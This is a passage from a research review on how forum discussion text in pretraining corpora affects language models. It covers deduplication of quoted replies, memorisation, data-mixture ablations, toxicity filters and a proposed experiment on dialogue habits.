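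The filter also treats any repeated line as a duplicate. As described, it would keep the first "Thanks, that worked!" and delete that line from every later thread. This is helpful for signatures, but deleting thanks and short answers removes some of the most conversational parts of a forum page. Soldaini and colleagues did not test for this.

| Method | Usenet quotation with ">" on each line | Unmarked quotation in a forum box |
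|---|---|---|
| Exact substring, 50 tokens | Misses it, except when two replies quote the same text in the same way | Finds it if it is long enough, and may cut either copy |
| MinHash | Misses it unless most of the reply is quotation | Misses it unless most of the reply is quotation |
| Exact paragraph | Misses it, with the same exception | Deletes the copy it processes second |

A method built for threads could compare each reply with the messages it might be quoting. *Making sense of electrical vehicle discussions using sentiment analysis* (2021) describes trying this with sequence alignment, which can match passages despite small interruptions. The researchers compared each comment with the opening post and the comment before it. This removed a fair portion of the quoted text, but comparing every pair of comments would have taken too much computing. Their dataset had only about 1,630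 comments, far fewer than a training corpus.

### How Usenet, Reddit and the web lost their copies

*A reduced redundancy USENET corpus (2005-2011)*, the download page for a corpus from the University of Alberta's Westbury Lab, describes how the compilers hashed the body of each article and discarded bodies with the same hash. This would catch crossposts and multiposts unless somebody had changed a character. The compilers also deleted lines beginning with ">" and other obvious quotations, then removed any paragraph that appeared more than twice.

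Removing the quotations and repeated paragraphs cut the corpus from 30 billion words to 7 billion, a fall of 77%. That is close to the 82% for the ten-message thread, but this may be a coincidence. The 77% also includes repeated signatures, spam and notices, and the page does not give separate figures.

According to the same page, the compilers left out articles of fewer than 500 words. Yet the word and text counts in the VARIENG catalogue give an average of only 267 words. The most likely explanation is that the compilers applied the minimum before they removed the quotations. If so, an article with 100 new words would have been included only if it also quoted at least 400 words. The corpus would then favour people who quoted heavily, even though the quotations have been removed.

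Soldaini and colleagues removed duplicates from Dolma's web pages in three stages. Matching web addresses removed 53.2% of documents, and matching full text removed 14.9% of the rest, leaving about 40% of the original documents. Matching paragraphs then removed 18.7% of paragraphs. An earlier program had already deleted about 70% of paragraphs, mostly headers and menus.

The first stage can discard later replies from threads that were still growing. If a crawler saved the same address in 2020 and again in 2022, this stage keeps only one version, which may be the earlier one.

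Soldaini and colleagues deduplicated Reddit less aggressively. Because the messages were short, they removed only exact copies of whole messages, a step they considered useful against copypasta. If two comments quote the same sentence but answer it differently, both remain in the data with their quotations intact. A copy of a joke also remains if one word has been changed.

Penedo and colleagues tested how far deduplication should go when they built FineWeb, a corpus from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. They first ran MinHash deduplication across all the snapshots, from newest to oldest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion of these tokens, scored little better on benchmarks than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated. When they instead deduplicated each snapshot separately,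 they kept 20 trillion tokens and got clearly better scores.

Penedo and colleagues trained one model on the 31 billion tokens of a 2013 snapshot that had survived global deduplication, and another on 171 billion tokens from the discarded text, after removing duplicates within the snapshot. The model trained on the discarded text performed better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. They suspect that most of the gain from deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can make models worse.

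The choice affects how often a model sees old threads. A thread that stayed online unchanged can appear in FineWeb once for every snapshot that includes it. Suppose the thread has ten messages, each on its own page and quoting all the earlier ones, and MinHash reduces the last seven pages to one, as in the earlier example. Each snapshot would then keep four pages containing the opening message, so that message would appear 200 times over 50 snapshots.

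More recent work tries to control the number of copies instead of removing as many as possible. *FineWeb2* (2025) kept one document from each cluster of duplicates in a multilingual corpus, recorded the cluster's size, and used it to decide how often to repeat the document in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a similar idea to passages. The most frequent repeated passages they inspected were mainly templates, menus and advertisements, while the rarer ones included ordinary paragraphs and reasonable quotations.

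Their rule keeps more copies of short or rare passages. For a passage of L characters that appears C times, the number to keep is

T = 1 + (C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1) − 1) × max(0, 1 − L/512), rounded up,

where N is about 33. An 80-character sentence that appears ten times keeps seven copies, but a passage of 512 characters or more keeps one. The program chooses copies by document number, so it can still delete an original message and keep its quotations.

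Wang and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on differently deduplicated versions of FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. They averaged each trained model's scores over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original corpus | 6.28 trillion | 51.9 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.5 |
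| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 0.80 trillion | 52.1 |
| MinHash, then exact substrings | 0.94 trillion | 52.8 |
| MinHash, then the rule above | 0.91 trillion | 52.9 |

Keeping only one copy of every passage gave worse results than keeping more copies of short and rare passages, which mildly supports exempting quotations from deduplication. However, the differences were small, the rule also kept extra copies of many passages that were not quotations, and none of the eight tests involved a conversation.

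### Memorisation and lost learning

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues measured how duplicates affect a model's output. They found that exact duplicates at least 50 tokens long made up 7.2% of the tokens in C4, a cleaned web corpus, and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared in C4 more than 61,000 times.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on three versions of C4. Each model generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. After one pass through the original corpus, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share was 0.14% for the model trained on C4 after exact-substring deduplication and 0.19% for the one trained on C4 after MinHash deduplication. Both models predicted new text about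 as well as the model trained on the original corpus, or better.

The researchers warned that deduplication might have a harmful effect they had not studied. Text that credits a source often appears in many documents, so a program could remove the credit and leave the content. In a thread, it could similarly remove "Ana wrote:" and keep Ana's words, which would make it harder to learn who is speaking.

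The risk of memorisation rises much faster than the number of copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated passages with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages with one. Models rarely generated passages they had seen only once, so even a thousandfold increase can leave the chance small. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites evidence that random test sequences need at least a few dozen copies before a model memorises them. A prolific poster's signature would easily exceed that number, but a message quoted nine times in one thread usually would not.

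Quotation marks within repeated text do little to prevent memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, added altered copies of 100-token passages to the training data of four small models. They measured memorisation by how easily someone could tell from a model's probabilities that it had trained on the original passage. When they inserted a random token after every 20 tokens, each altered copy had 83% of the effect of an exact one. With ten random tokens in each gap, it had 70%.

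A ">" at the start of each 20-token line is a similar interruption. If the results carry over, the opening message of the ten-message thread and its nine quotations would have the effect of seven to nine exact copies. The marks might reduce memorisation even less than random tokens do, because a model can easily learn to predict them. Exact-substring deduplication would miss these quotations, but they would still add to memorisation.

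Near copies are also common in real corpora. In SlimPajama, a deduplicated corpus, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies with about a tenth of the tokens changed. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, reported that almost 30% of duplicated passages in the Pile also had near copies.

Corpus size also affects how well models memorise repeated text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models memorised passages less well in the larger corpus, and they could forget passages that stopped appearing partway through training. A signature repeated 200 times is therefore a greater memorisation risk in a specialised Usenet model than in a model trained on trillions of tokens of other text.

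Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text that isn't repeated. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from repeating a smaller sample. Repeating a large sample a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny one thousands of times. Sample sizes between these extremes did the most harm. When the sample was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size. The researchers suspect that in this range a model can memorise the sample but must use much of its capacity to do so.

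Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths matched to model size. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at about 155 repeats, where it performed no better than a model trained on unique text with 67% of the compute. Their smallest, with 34 million parameters, did worst at about 1,400 repeats. If this trend continued, a model with about 6 billion parameters would do worst at ten repeats, but that is more than 15 times the size of any model they trained.

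Quoted text probably does less damage than this in most corpora, because there is less of it. Reddit makes up only about 3% of Dolma, and quotations are a fraction of that. Wei and colleagues' insertions made up 0.08% of their smaller corpus, and they saw no loss of general ability. This reasoning would not apply to a corpus made largely of untrimmed Usenet articles.

People also ask the same question in thousands of threads without copying one another. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that as models become more capable, a text and its translation push their parameters in more similar directions during training. By extension, a large model may gain little from the thousandth thread about flat bread. Shilov and colleagues found that memorisation depends mainly on shared words, not shared meaning. The two results are compatible because a model can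 learn nothing new from a paraphrase without becoming able to recite it.

### Does quoting teach a model to restate the question?

None of these experiments isolates quoted replies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues studied web pages, news and Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues did insert conversations, but their aim was to test whether a model would reveal the speakers' personal details. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that it is still unclear whether the effects of duplication vary by kind of text. The deduplication studies measure prediction, memorisation and benchmark scores, so they cannot show whether quotation affects how a model converses.

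Research on copying inside language models gives some indirect evidence. Induction heads do part of this copying. They are components that match the current token to an earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it. For example, if Ana's question is in the context and the model has just produced "> My bread", an induction head can match "bread" to its earlier occurrence and make "comes", the next word in her question, more likely.

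Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads are more likely to form when pairs of neighbouring tokens recur often and reliably. A document that contains a message and a quotation of it has many such pairs. Computer programs, song lyrics and contracts do too, so a model can learn to copy without training on threads.

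Repetition across documents can make models worse at copying from their context. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens came from data repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as models a third of their size. Their general performance fell by at most the equivalent of a 15% cut in size. Their induction heads also got worse at finding earlier matches. A model that has memorised a passage can predict it without using the context, so training on that passage does less to develop copying.

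A quotation may therefore encourage copying when the original is in the same document, and memorising when it is in a separate one. The experiments used whole documents repeated many times, so the effect of ordinary quotation could be much weaker.

A model's ability to copy text is also different from its tendency to do so. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied small assistants that sometimes respond to a prompt by repeating it. They collected prompts likely to cause this, many of which were assistants' own replies fed back as if a user had written them. They counted a response only if it began with at least 40% of the prompt, word for word. With ordinary random sampling, the rate for the six full-precision models ranged from almost zero to 9%. Because of how the prompts were chosen, these rates are weak evidence of how often the models repeat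 prompts in everyday use.

They then disabled the 16 attention heads that were best at matching earlier text. In Gemma, the model that repeated prompts most often in this experiment, the repetition rate fell from 5% to zero. Disabling 16 random heads lowered it only to 4.7%. In another test, the researchers forced Gemma to begin its answer with the first five tokens of a prompt it did not normally repeat. It went on to repeat at least 40% of the prompt in about 40% of cases. Copying heads seem to explain how a repetition continues, but not why a model starts one.

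The researchers also checked whether the repeated prompts resembled the example dialogues used in post-training. For OLMo, 33% of the prompts it repeated shared their first five words with one of these dialogues, compared with 9% of the other prompts. For SmolLM, the figures were 26% and 18%. This link is weak, and the researchers did not search the pretraining data, where most forum text would be.

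Their definition would also miss the most common forms of quotation in threads, such as replies that begin with ">" or "You wrote:", as well as paraphrases. Those cases matter most here. A model that had learned to restate messages from Usenet might be expected to use Usenet's marks, at least before post-training. Flashback-GPT did learn to quote in its forum's format, though often inaccurately. Opening with "You're asking why your bread is flat" is a different habit, which an assistant could have learned from example dialogues or from raters who like to see that it understood the question.

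Quoted text in forum archives is therefore a plausible cause of forum-style quoting in base models, but a much weaker explanation for assistants restating what users say. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports a strong correlation between repetition in training data and repetitive output, and found that making a model ignore repeated words during training reduced the problem. But it studied models that get stuck repeating themselves, which is a different habit from repeating the user.

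A direct test would be to train identical models on the same threads with the quotations kept, removed, or replaced by unrelated text of the same length. The replacement would separate the effect of copying from the effect of message length. Researchers could train on each version twice, once with each thread as a single document and once with each message as its own document, then count how often the models quote or paraphrase a new message before answering it. Repeating the count after giving all the models the same post-training would show whether the habit survives in an assistant.

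## Pretraining experiments that vary the share of discussion text

Four research groups have run experiments that bear on how much discussion text to include in a corpus. Three trained models on different mixtures of text, and one tried to erase single sources from a trained model. In the two experiments that came closest to isolating discussion text, adding or removing some of it changed average test scores by less than a point. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and toxic language, but none involved holding a conversation.

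### Models trained on one kind of text

Myntti and colleagues trained 12 models, each on a single register, or kind, of web text. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, repeating text if its register had less than that. They chose a version of HPLT v2 with little cleaning, because cleaning might remove more from some registers than from others. They averaged each model's accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests.

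| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that are both instructions and information | 46.5% |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Speech, such as interviews | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
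| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

Interactive discussion ranked seventh of the 12, below instructions, description and opinion but above news. The extractor used on HPLT v2's text may have damaged the threads by dropping usernames or quotation marks.

The models' rankings varied a lot from test to test. The how-to model was among the best at physical common sense and completing passages, but among the worst on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The informational description model was best on MMLU and school science. The opinion model did well on general common sense and social reasoning, and the narrative model did well on social reasoning and working out what a pronoun refers to. The discussion model's ranking also varied widely, but Myntti and colleagues name no test on which it stood out.

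They plot the individual scores without tabulating them, but their averages reveal one. They give two for each model. One counts MMLU as a single test, and the other counts its 57 subjects separately. If M is the discussion model's MMLU score and S is the sum of its other eight scores, then

(M + S)/9 = 0.4307 and (57M + S)/65 = 0.2984,

so M is about 0.277. Guessing would give 0.25. The model trained on all registers scored 0.307 by the same calculation. On the other eight tests, the discussion model averaged 45.0%.

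### Adding discussion to a mixture

In a second experiment, Myntti and colleagues combined registers in equal parts, starting with three strong ones and adding others one at a time. Each model still trained on 100 billion tokens. The MMLU scores below come from the same calculation.

| Mixture | Average accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction-information hybrid, how-to instructions and descriptions | 46.6% | 29.8% |
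| The same, plus opinion | 47.5% | 30.9% |
| The same, plus opinion and narrative | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| The same, plus opinion, narrative and discussion | 46.4% | 30.2% |
| The same, plus opinion, narrative, discussion and speech | 46.5% | 30.3% |

Adding discussion lowered the average by 0.9 points, even though the MMLU score rose slightly. The researchers suggest that discussion text may harm the abilities these tests measure, or may just be less useful than the text it displaced. Because the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, adding 16.7 billion tokens of discussion meant removing 3.3 billion from each of the other five kinds of text.

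An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping all 100 billion tokens of the five-part mixture and adding 20 billion tokens of discussion. If the score still fell, displacement could not be the reason.

A third possibility is that the 0.9-point drop was due to chance. Myntti and colleagues trained each mixture only once, and Li and colleagues found variation of about that size between repeated runs. Speech had done even worse than discussion as a single source, yet adding it made almost no difference.

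Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, let a statistical procedure choose the proportions. They sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats. Comment sections and discussion forums share one format, because the language model that labelled the pages had trouble telling them apart. Together they make up 8.3% of the text. Sites with an explicit question-and-answer format, such as Stack Exchange, have a format of their own and make up 0.8%. The procedure has three steps:

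1. Train 512 very small models on random mixtures of the formats.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts, from a mixture, how well a language model will do on MMLU and on HellaSwag, the passage-completion test that Soldaini and colleagues used when they compared thread formats for Dolma.
3. Search for the mixture with the best predicted result, using no format at more than 6.5 times its natural share.

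The best share of discussion depended on the test. The procedure left comment sections and forums almost unchanged at 8.7% for MMLU but cut them to 4.8% for HellaSwag. This fits the second experiment by Myntti and colleagues, in which discussion text did not visibly lower the MMLU score but did lower the average of the other tests.

For both tests together, the procedure set the share of comment sections and forums at 6.2% but raised the share of question-and-answer sites from 0.8% to 2.8%. Kandpal and colleagues also favoured Stack Exchange over other discussion text in the last part of Comma's training.

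Wettig and colleagues then trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on this mixture. It averaged 53.4% on nine tests, compared with 51.6% for a model trained on the original proportions. The smaller share of forum text may have contributed little to the gain, because the new mixture also had more than five times as many tutorials and six times as much academic writing.

### Removing or unlearning a source

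Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on altered versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile. In one experiment, they divided the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups and, to see the effect of removing each group, trained a model without it. They fine-tuned these models to answer questions and tested them on 27 question sets.

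They also measured toxic output by giving each model the beginnings of passages, sampling continuations, and scoring these with Perspective, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on forum comments. For most of the passages, they counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the whole Pile.

| Group removed | Share of text removed | Question answering | Toxic output |
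|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.4 | −5.2 |
| Biomedical articles | 14.9% | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Legal text | 9.0% | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| "Social" | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Removing the social group had almost no effect on either average. Removing books reduced toxic output the most, which makes sense because books had the most profanity and sexual content of any group.

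However, the social group is a poor proxy for discussion text. It combines the Ubuntu chat logs, Hacker News and the Enron emails with film subtitles, YouTube subtitles and proceedings of the European Parliament. The three discussion archives make up only about a third of the group by size. Stack Exchange, the Pile's largest discussion source, is in the group for code and mathematics, and the Common Crawl group presumably contains forum pages as well. So all nine models trained on some discussion text, and no model had only discussion text removed.

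The experiment also removed only about 1% of the corpus, so it cannot show what happens when discussion text makes up a much larger share. By the researchers' own count, forums, social media and other conversations supplied half the training data for Google's LaMDA and PaLM.

Retraining a large model for every source is expensive. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, instead tried to make an existing model, Llama-2-7B, unlearn one corpus at a time:

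1. Run training in reverse on the target corpus, so that its text becomes less probable.
2. Keep checking the model's perplexity on a sample of other text. If it rises, train normally on other text until it recovers, then return to the first step.
3. Stop when the model finds the target text as hard to predict as the original model found a scrambled version, made by cutting the text into short pieces and shuffling them.

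They applied this to 48 datasets, including books, Wikipedia, research papers, code and web text, and tested nine broad abilities. They split Stack Exchange, the only discussion archive, into posts with more likes and posts with fewer. Unlearning the more popular posts noticeably hurt Llama's handling of long texts and some difficult reasoning tasks. Across all the tests, unlearning Stack Exchange had similar effects to unlearning mathematical text.

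The resemblance to mathematics could come from Stack Exchange's subjects as easily as from its conversations, and unlearning does not separate sources cleanly enough to tell. In a trial, Zhao and colleagues had Llama unlearn Wikipedia's mathematics articles. Its perplexity on mathematics rose from 5.6 to 28.1, as intended, but it also rose from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics and from 6.2 to 7.1 on psychology. The researchers see the damage to related subjects as a sign that the method works. It is a problem for studying dialogue, because a model that unlearned Stack Exchange would lose facts about programming along with examples of people answering each other.

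The stopping rule also lets the unlearning go too far. A model that had never trained on Stack Exchange would still predict its posts better than it predicts scrambled words, because it would have learned English elsewhere. The unlearned model is therefore worse at predicting these posts than a model that never saw them. Llama 2 may not have trained on these exact texts, which come from RedPajama, a public imitation of the first LLaMA's training data.

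### Toxicity and quality filters

Many corpus builders filter out toxic or low-quality pages, which can change how much discussion text remains even though they rarely set out to remove forums. Longpre and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on C4. Their toxicity filter removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold between 0 and 1, so a lower threshold removed more. They also tried removing the least toxic documents. Their quality filter removed documents that looked least like Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The table shows changes relative to unfiltered C4.

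| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxic text | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Quality, mild | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
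| Quality, strict | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |

With unfiltered training data, 42% of harmless openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The strictest toxicity filter reduced this to 20%, but it also made the model somewhat worse at answering questions and at recognising toxic language, even after fine-tuning on examples of it. Part of the loss in question answering may come from training on less varied text, since the filter removed 39% of the corpus.

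The quality filter made toxic output more common, which surprised the researchers because they had expected low-quality text to be more toxic. In these corpora, however, highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than mild ones. Removing the best-scoring documents also increased toxic output, so the quality score alone cannot explain the result.

The experiment used Perspective both to select the training text and to score the output, so a model could get a low score by avoiding the language Perspective recognises while still being unpleasant. C4 does not label its forum pages, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from threads.

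Popular quality filters can have opposite effects on discussion text. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, reduced comment sections and forums from 8.3% to 4.4% of the text. The DCLM filter, which favours text resembling a collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, raised them to 12.4%. Switching between these filters would change the share of discussion text almost threefold, perhaps without the developer noticing.

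### Social reasoning

If discussion text teaches models about people, the effect might appear on Social IQa, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations. Wettig and colleagues report scores for six models whose share of comment sections and forums is known:

| How the researchers chose the text | Comment sections and forums | Social IQa score |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 4.4% | 47.9% |
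| Format mixture for HellaSwag | 4.8% | 48.7% |
| Format mixture for both tests | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Original proportions | 8.3% | 49.9% |
| Format mixture for MMLU | 8.7% | 50.6% |
| DCLM filter | 12.4% | 50.7% |

The three models with the most discussion text have the three highest Social IQa scores, and the correlation across all six models is 0.82. This is suggestive, but the scores span only 3.3 points, each score comes from one training run, and the shares of many other formats also changed. Tutorials, for example, grew from 3.6% to about 20% in two lower-scoring mixtures, which scored 48.7% and 47.4%.

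The other experiments give this idea little support. When Myntti and colleagues tracked Social IQa scores during training, the two models that improved most gained only about three percentage points, and neither was the discussion model. The questions may be too hard for models of this size, or may depend too much on skills that no single register teaches.

Longpre and colleagues included Social IQa in a group of three common-sense tests. Scores on the group fell by 3.5 after they removed the Pile's social sources. But scores fell whichever sources they removed, and six of the other eight removals lowered them more, so the drop is weak evidence that conversations teach social sense.

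Social IQa also does not test most of what a conversation requires. A model can choose the right explanation for a character's feelings and still interrupt, flatter or insult the person it is talking to.

### Why the tests are mostly about knowledge

Small base models are bad at conversation, whatever their training data. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem because the model never has to write a reply. Myntti and colleagues used nine tests that Penedo and colleagues had selected for their steady results with small models early in training.

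These tests also take little compute. Myntti and colleagues tested 19 models at 50 points each during training, and each evaluation took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Paying people to hold conversations with all 950 checkpoints would have been impractical.

Many developers also want to improve knowledge and reasoning first, and their choice of tests shapes what counts as good data. Wettig and colleagues point out that the best mixture for MMLU is very different from the best one for HellaSwag, so data quality depends on the test. Myntti and colleagues concede that their tests put lyrics at a disadvantage because none of them measures poetry writing. Discussion text is at the same disadvantage when no test measures how well a model answers a person.

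Some 2026 studies measure social skills after a change in post-training data rather than pretraining data. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on increasing portions of a dataset built by simulating users' mental states. Qwen2.5-7B's score on one test of personalised replies rose from 23.4% to 36.5% with an eighth of the data, and to 37.9% with half. Results on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, varied between models.

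*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small models negotiated better after training on worked examples in which the model infers what the other side wants, acts, and anticipates the response. These examples helped more than ordinary fine-tuning. Prompting an untrained model to follow the same steps made it negotiate worse.

So a modest amount of targeted data can change how a model interacts with people. But because the models in both studies had already finished pretraining, neither study can show what forum text contributed during that stage.

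### An ablation that would measure dialogue habits

A direct test could use models about the size of those that Wettig and colleagues trained, with 1.4 billion parameters and 29 billion tokens. Every model would share the same 80% of its training text, with forum pages removed. Only the remaining 20% would differ:

1. One version would fill it with articles and blog posts on the same subjects as the threads, but no threads.
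2. Three versions would replace some or all of that prose with threads, to reach 3%, 10% and 20% of the total. These amounts are close to the share of Reddit in Dolma, of forum text in ordinary web pages, and of discussion archives in Comma's training data.
3. One version would contain 20% threads with the messages shuffled between them, so that the words and tone stayed the same but replies no longer answered anything.

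Because the shared text stays fixed, threads would not displace it. Matching the subjects would prevent a loss of knowledge from being mistaken for a loss of conversational skill. The shuffled version would show whether a habit depends on the order of replies or only on how people write in forums. Researchers have already trained models on increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously hostile forum, but they did so to study toxicity.

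The researchers would need to remove forum pages from the shared text carefully. Wettig and colleagues' classifier matched a much larger model's labels only 80.5% of the time on the format it handled worst. If it missed a fifth of forum pages, about 1.7% of the text would still be discussion, more than half the 3% dose. To reduce this, the researchers could also remove pages that a register classifier flags, then check a sample by hand.

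After pretraining, each model would continue the same set of unfinished conversations, with speakers labelled and the same decoding settings. The settings matter because BlenderBot's short replies came largely from its decoding method. The tests could cover all six habits:

| Habit | Conversation given to the model | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Questions that need a word, a sentence or a paragraph | Tokens before the model ends its turn |
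| Tone | The same request in polite and rude wording | The difference in hostile replies, according to human raters |
| Agreement | The same question with a correct opinion, a wrong one or none | How often the model adopts the wrong opinion |
| Quoting | New messages of different lengths | How much of the message the reply repeats, with or without ">" |
| Keeping to one speaker | Exchanges between two or three people | Replies that add someone else's turn or claim someone else's details |
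| Ending the exchange | Exchanges in which the user has said thanks | Whether the model closes politely, stops or carries on |

Existing comprehension tests would be a useful addition to these experiments. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses several, including tests of sarcasm, indirect speech and whether one speaker agrees with another. When a model answers a sarcastic remark badly, such tests could help show whether it failed to detect the sarcasm or detected it and gave a rude reply anyway.

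Rare habits need many replies. Suppose 5% of one model's replies confuse the speakers and 7% of another's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

replies from each model, all to separate conversations. They would also need to train each version several times to allow for chance.

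The experiment would need a moderate amount of computing. One training run of this size took Wettig and colleagues 183 hours on an H100, a common processor for AI work. Three runs of each of the five versions would take 2,745 hours, or less than two days on 64 processors. Rating the replies might cost more than the computing.

Finally, the researchers would fine-tune every model on the same small set of polite dialogues and repeat the tests. Even the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot could chat after fine-tuning, so models of this size should be able to as well. If a habit grew stronger with the share of threads and remained after fine-tuning, that would be strong evidence that forum text can shape a finished assistant. If the habit appeared only in the base models, fine-tuning would have hidden or removed it, and the choice of example dialogues would matter more than the archive.

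## Experiments on hostile forum text

A model could learn three habits from a flame war. Suppose the model joins the baking thread after Ben has asked Ana, "Did you even read the date on the packet?"

- It might use hostile words, insulting people or swearing even when nobody has provoked it.
- It might reply in kind, staying polite until somebody is rude to it. If it were playing Ana, it might answer Ben, "Did you even read my question?"
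- It might side with the attacker. A bystander who writes "I know, right? It's printed on the front" has joined in against Ana without using a hostile word.

Each habit needs its own test. Researchers can find hostile words by scoring a model's output. To detect replying in kind, they have to compare the model's answers to polite and rude versions of the same message. To detect siding, someone has to judge whether a reply agrees with an attack. Most experiments in this area measure only hostile words.

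### How common hostility is

Most archived messages are not hostile. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* analyses about 500 million comments from eight platforms, including Reddit and Usenet. The share of toxic comments was 4% in Facebook discussions of vaccines, 7% in Reddit discussions of climate change and 13% on the social network Gab. Longer conversations contained more toxic speech. Keeping only the longest chain in each thread, as OPT-175B's developers did, may therefore have raised the share of hostile text.

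Some communities are far more toxic than average. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* follows the users of two communities that Reddit banned. On Reddit, the average share of toxic comments was 21% in one community and 29% in the other. After users moved to Voat, a less regulated site, the shares rose to 30% and 36%. The two studies may measure toxicity differently, so the 7% and 29% figures are only roughly comparable.

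These figures are for individual comments. The share of threads with some hostility could still be high, although one rude comment does not make a thread a flame war. If 7% of comments were toxic and they were scattered at random, the chance that a ten-comment thread contained at least one would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. Hostile comments tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower.

Research on conversations that turn hostile, or "derail", provides better evidence of how this happens than of how often. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) assembled 4,188 conversations between Wikipedia editors and 6,842 from ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating community. They paired each derailed conversation with a civil one from the same page or post, so the 50% derailment rate in their data does not reflect how often conversations derail on either site.

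In one of their examples, two editors disagree about how long a Belgian political crisis lasted. One keeps asking for sources and the other keeps dismissing the requests. None of these comments is openly offensive, but the tension is obvious, and the exchange ends in a personal attack. The researchers built a program that forecasts derailment from the conversation so far. On average, it gave its warning three comments before the first openly toxic one. A filter that checks messages one at a time would remove the attack from such a thread and leave the quarrel that led up to it.

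### Toxic text in web corpora

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, looked for toxic text in WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2, and in OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Perspective, the classifier that Longpre and colleagues also used for their filters, rated 4.3% of WebText documents and 2.1% of OpenWebText documents as more likely toxic than not. WebText had the higher rate even though OpenAI had blocked some offensive Reddit communities.

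At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3% of the corpus, came from links shared in communities that Reddit had banned or placed under quarantine, which restricts access. WebText contained at least 40,000 pages linked from The_Donald, a quarantined community, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, a banned one. Because both corpora consist of linked pages, these documents show what hostile communities read but contain few of their arguments.

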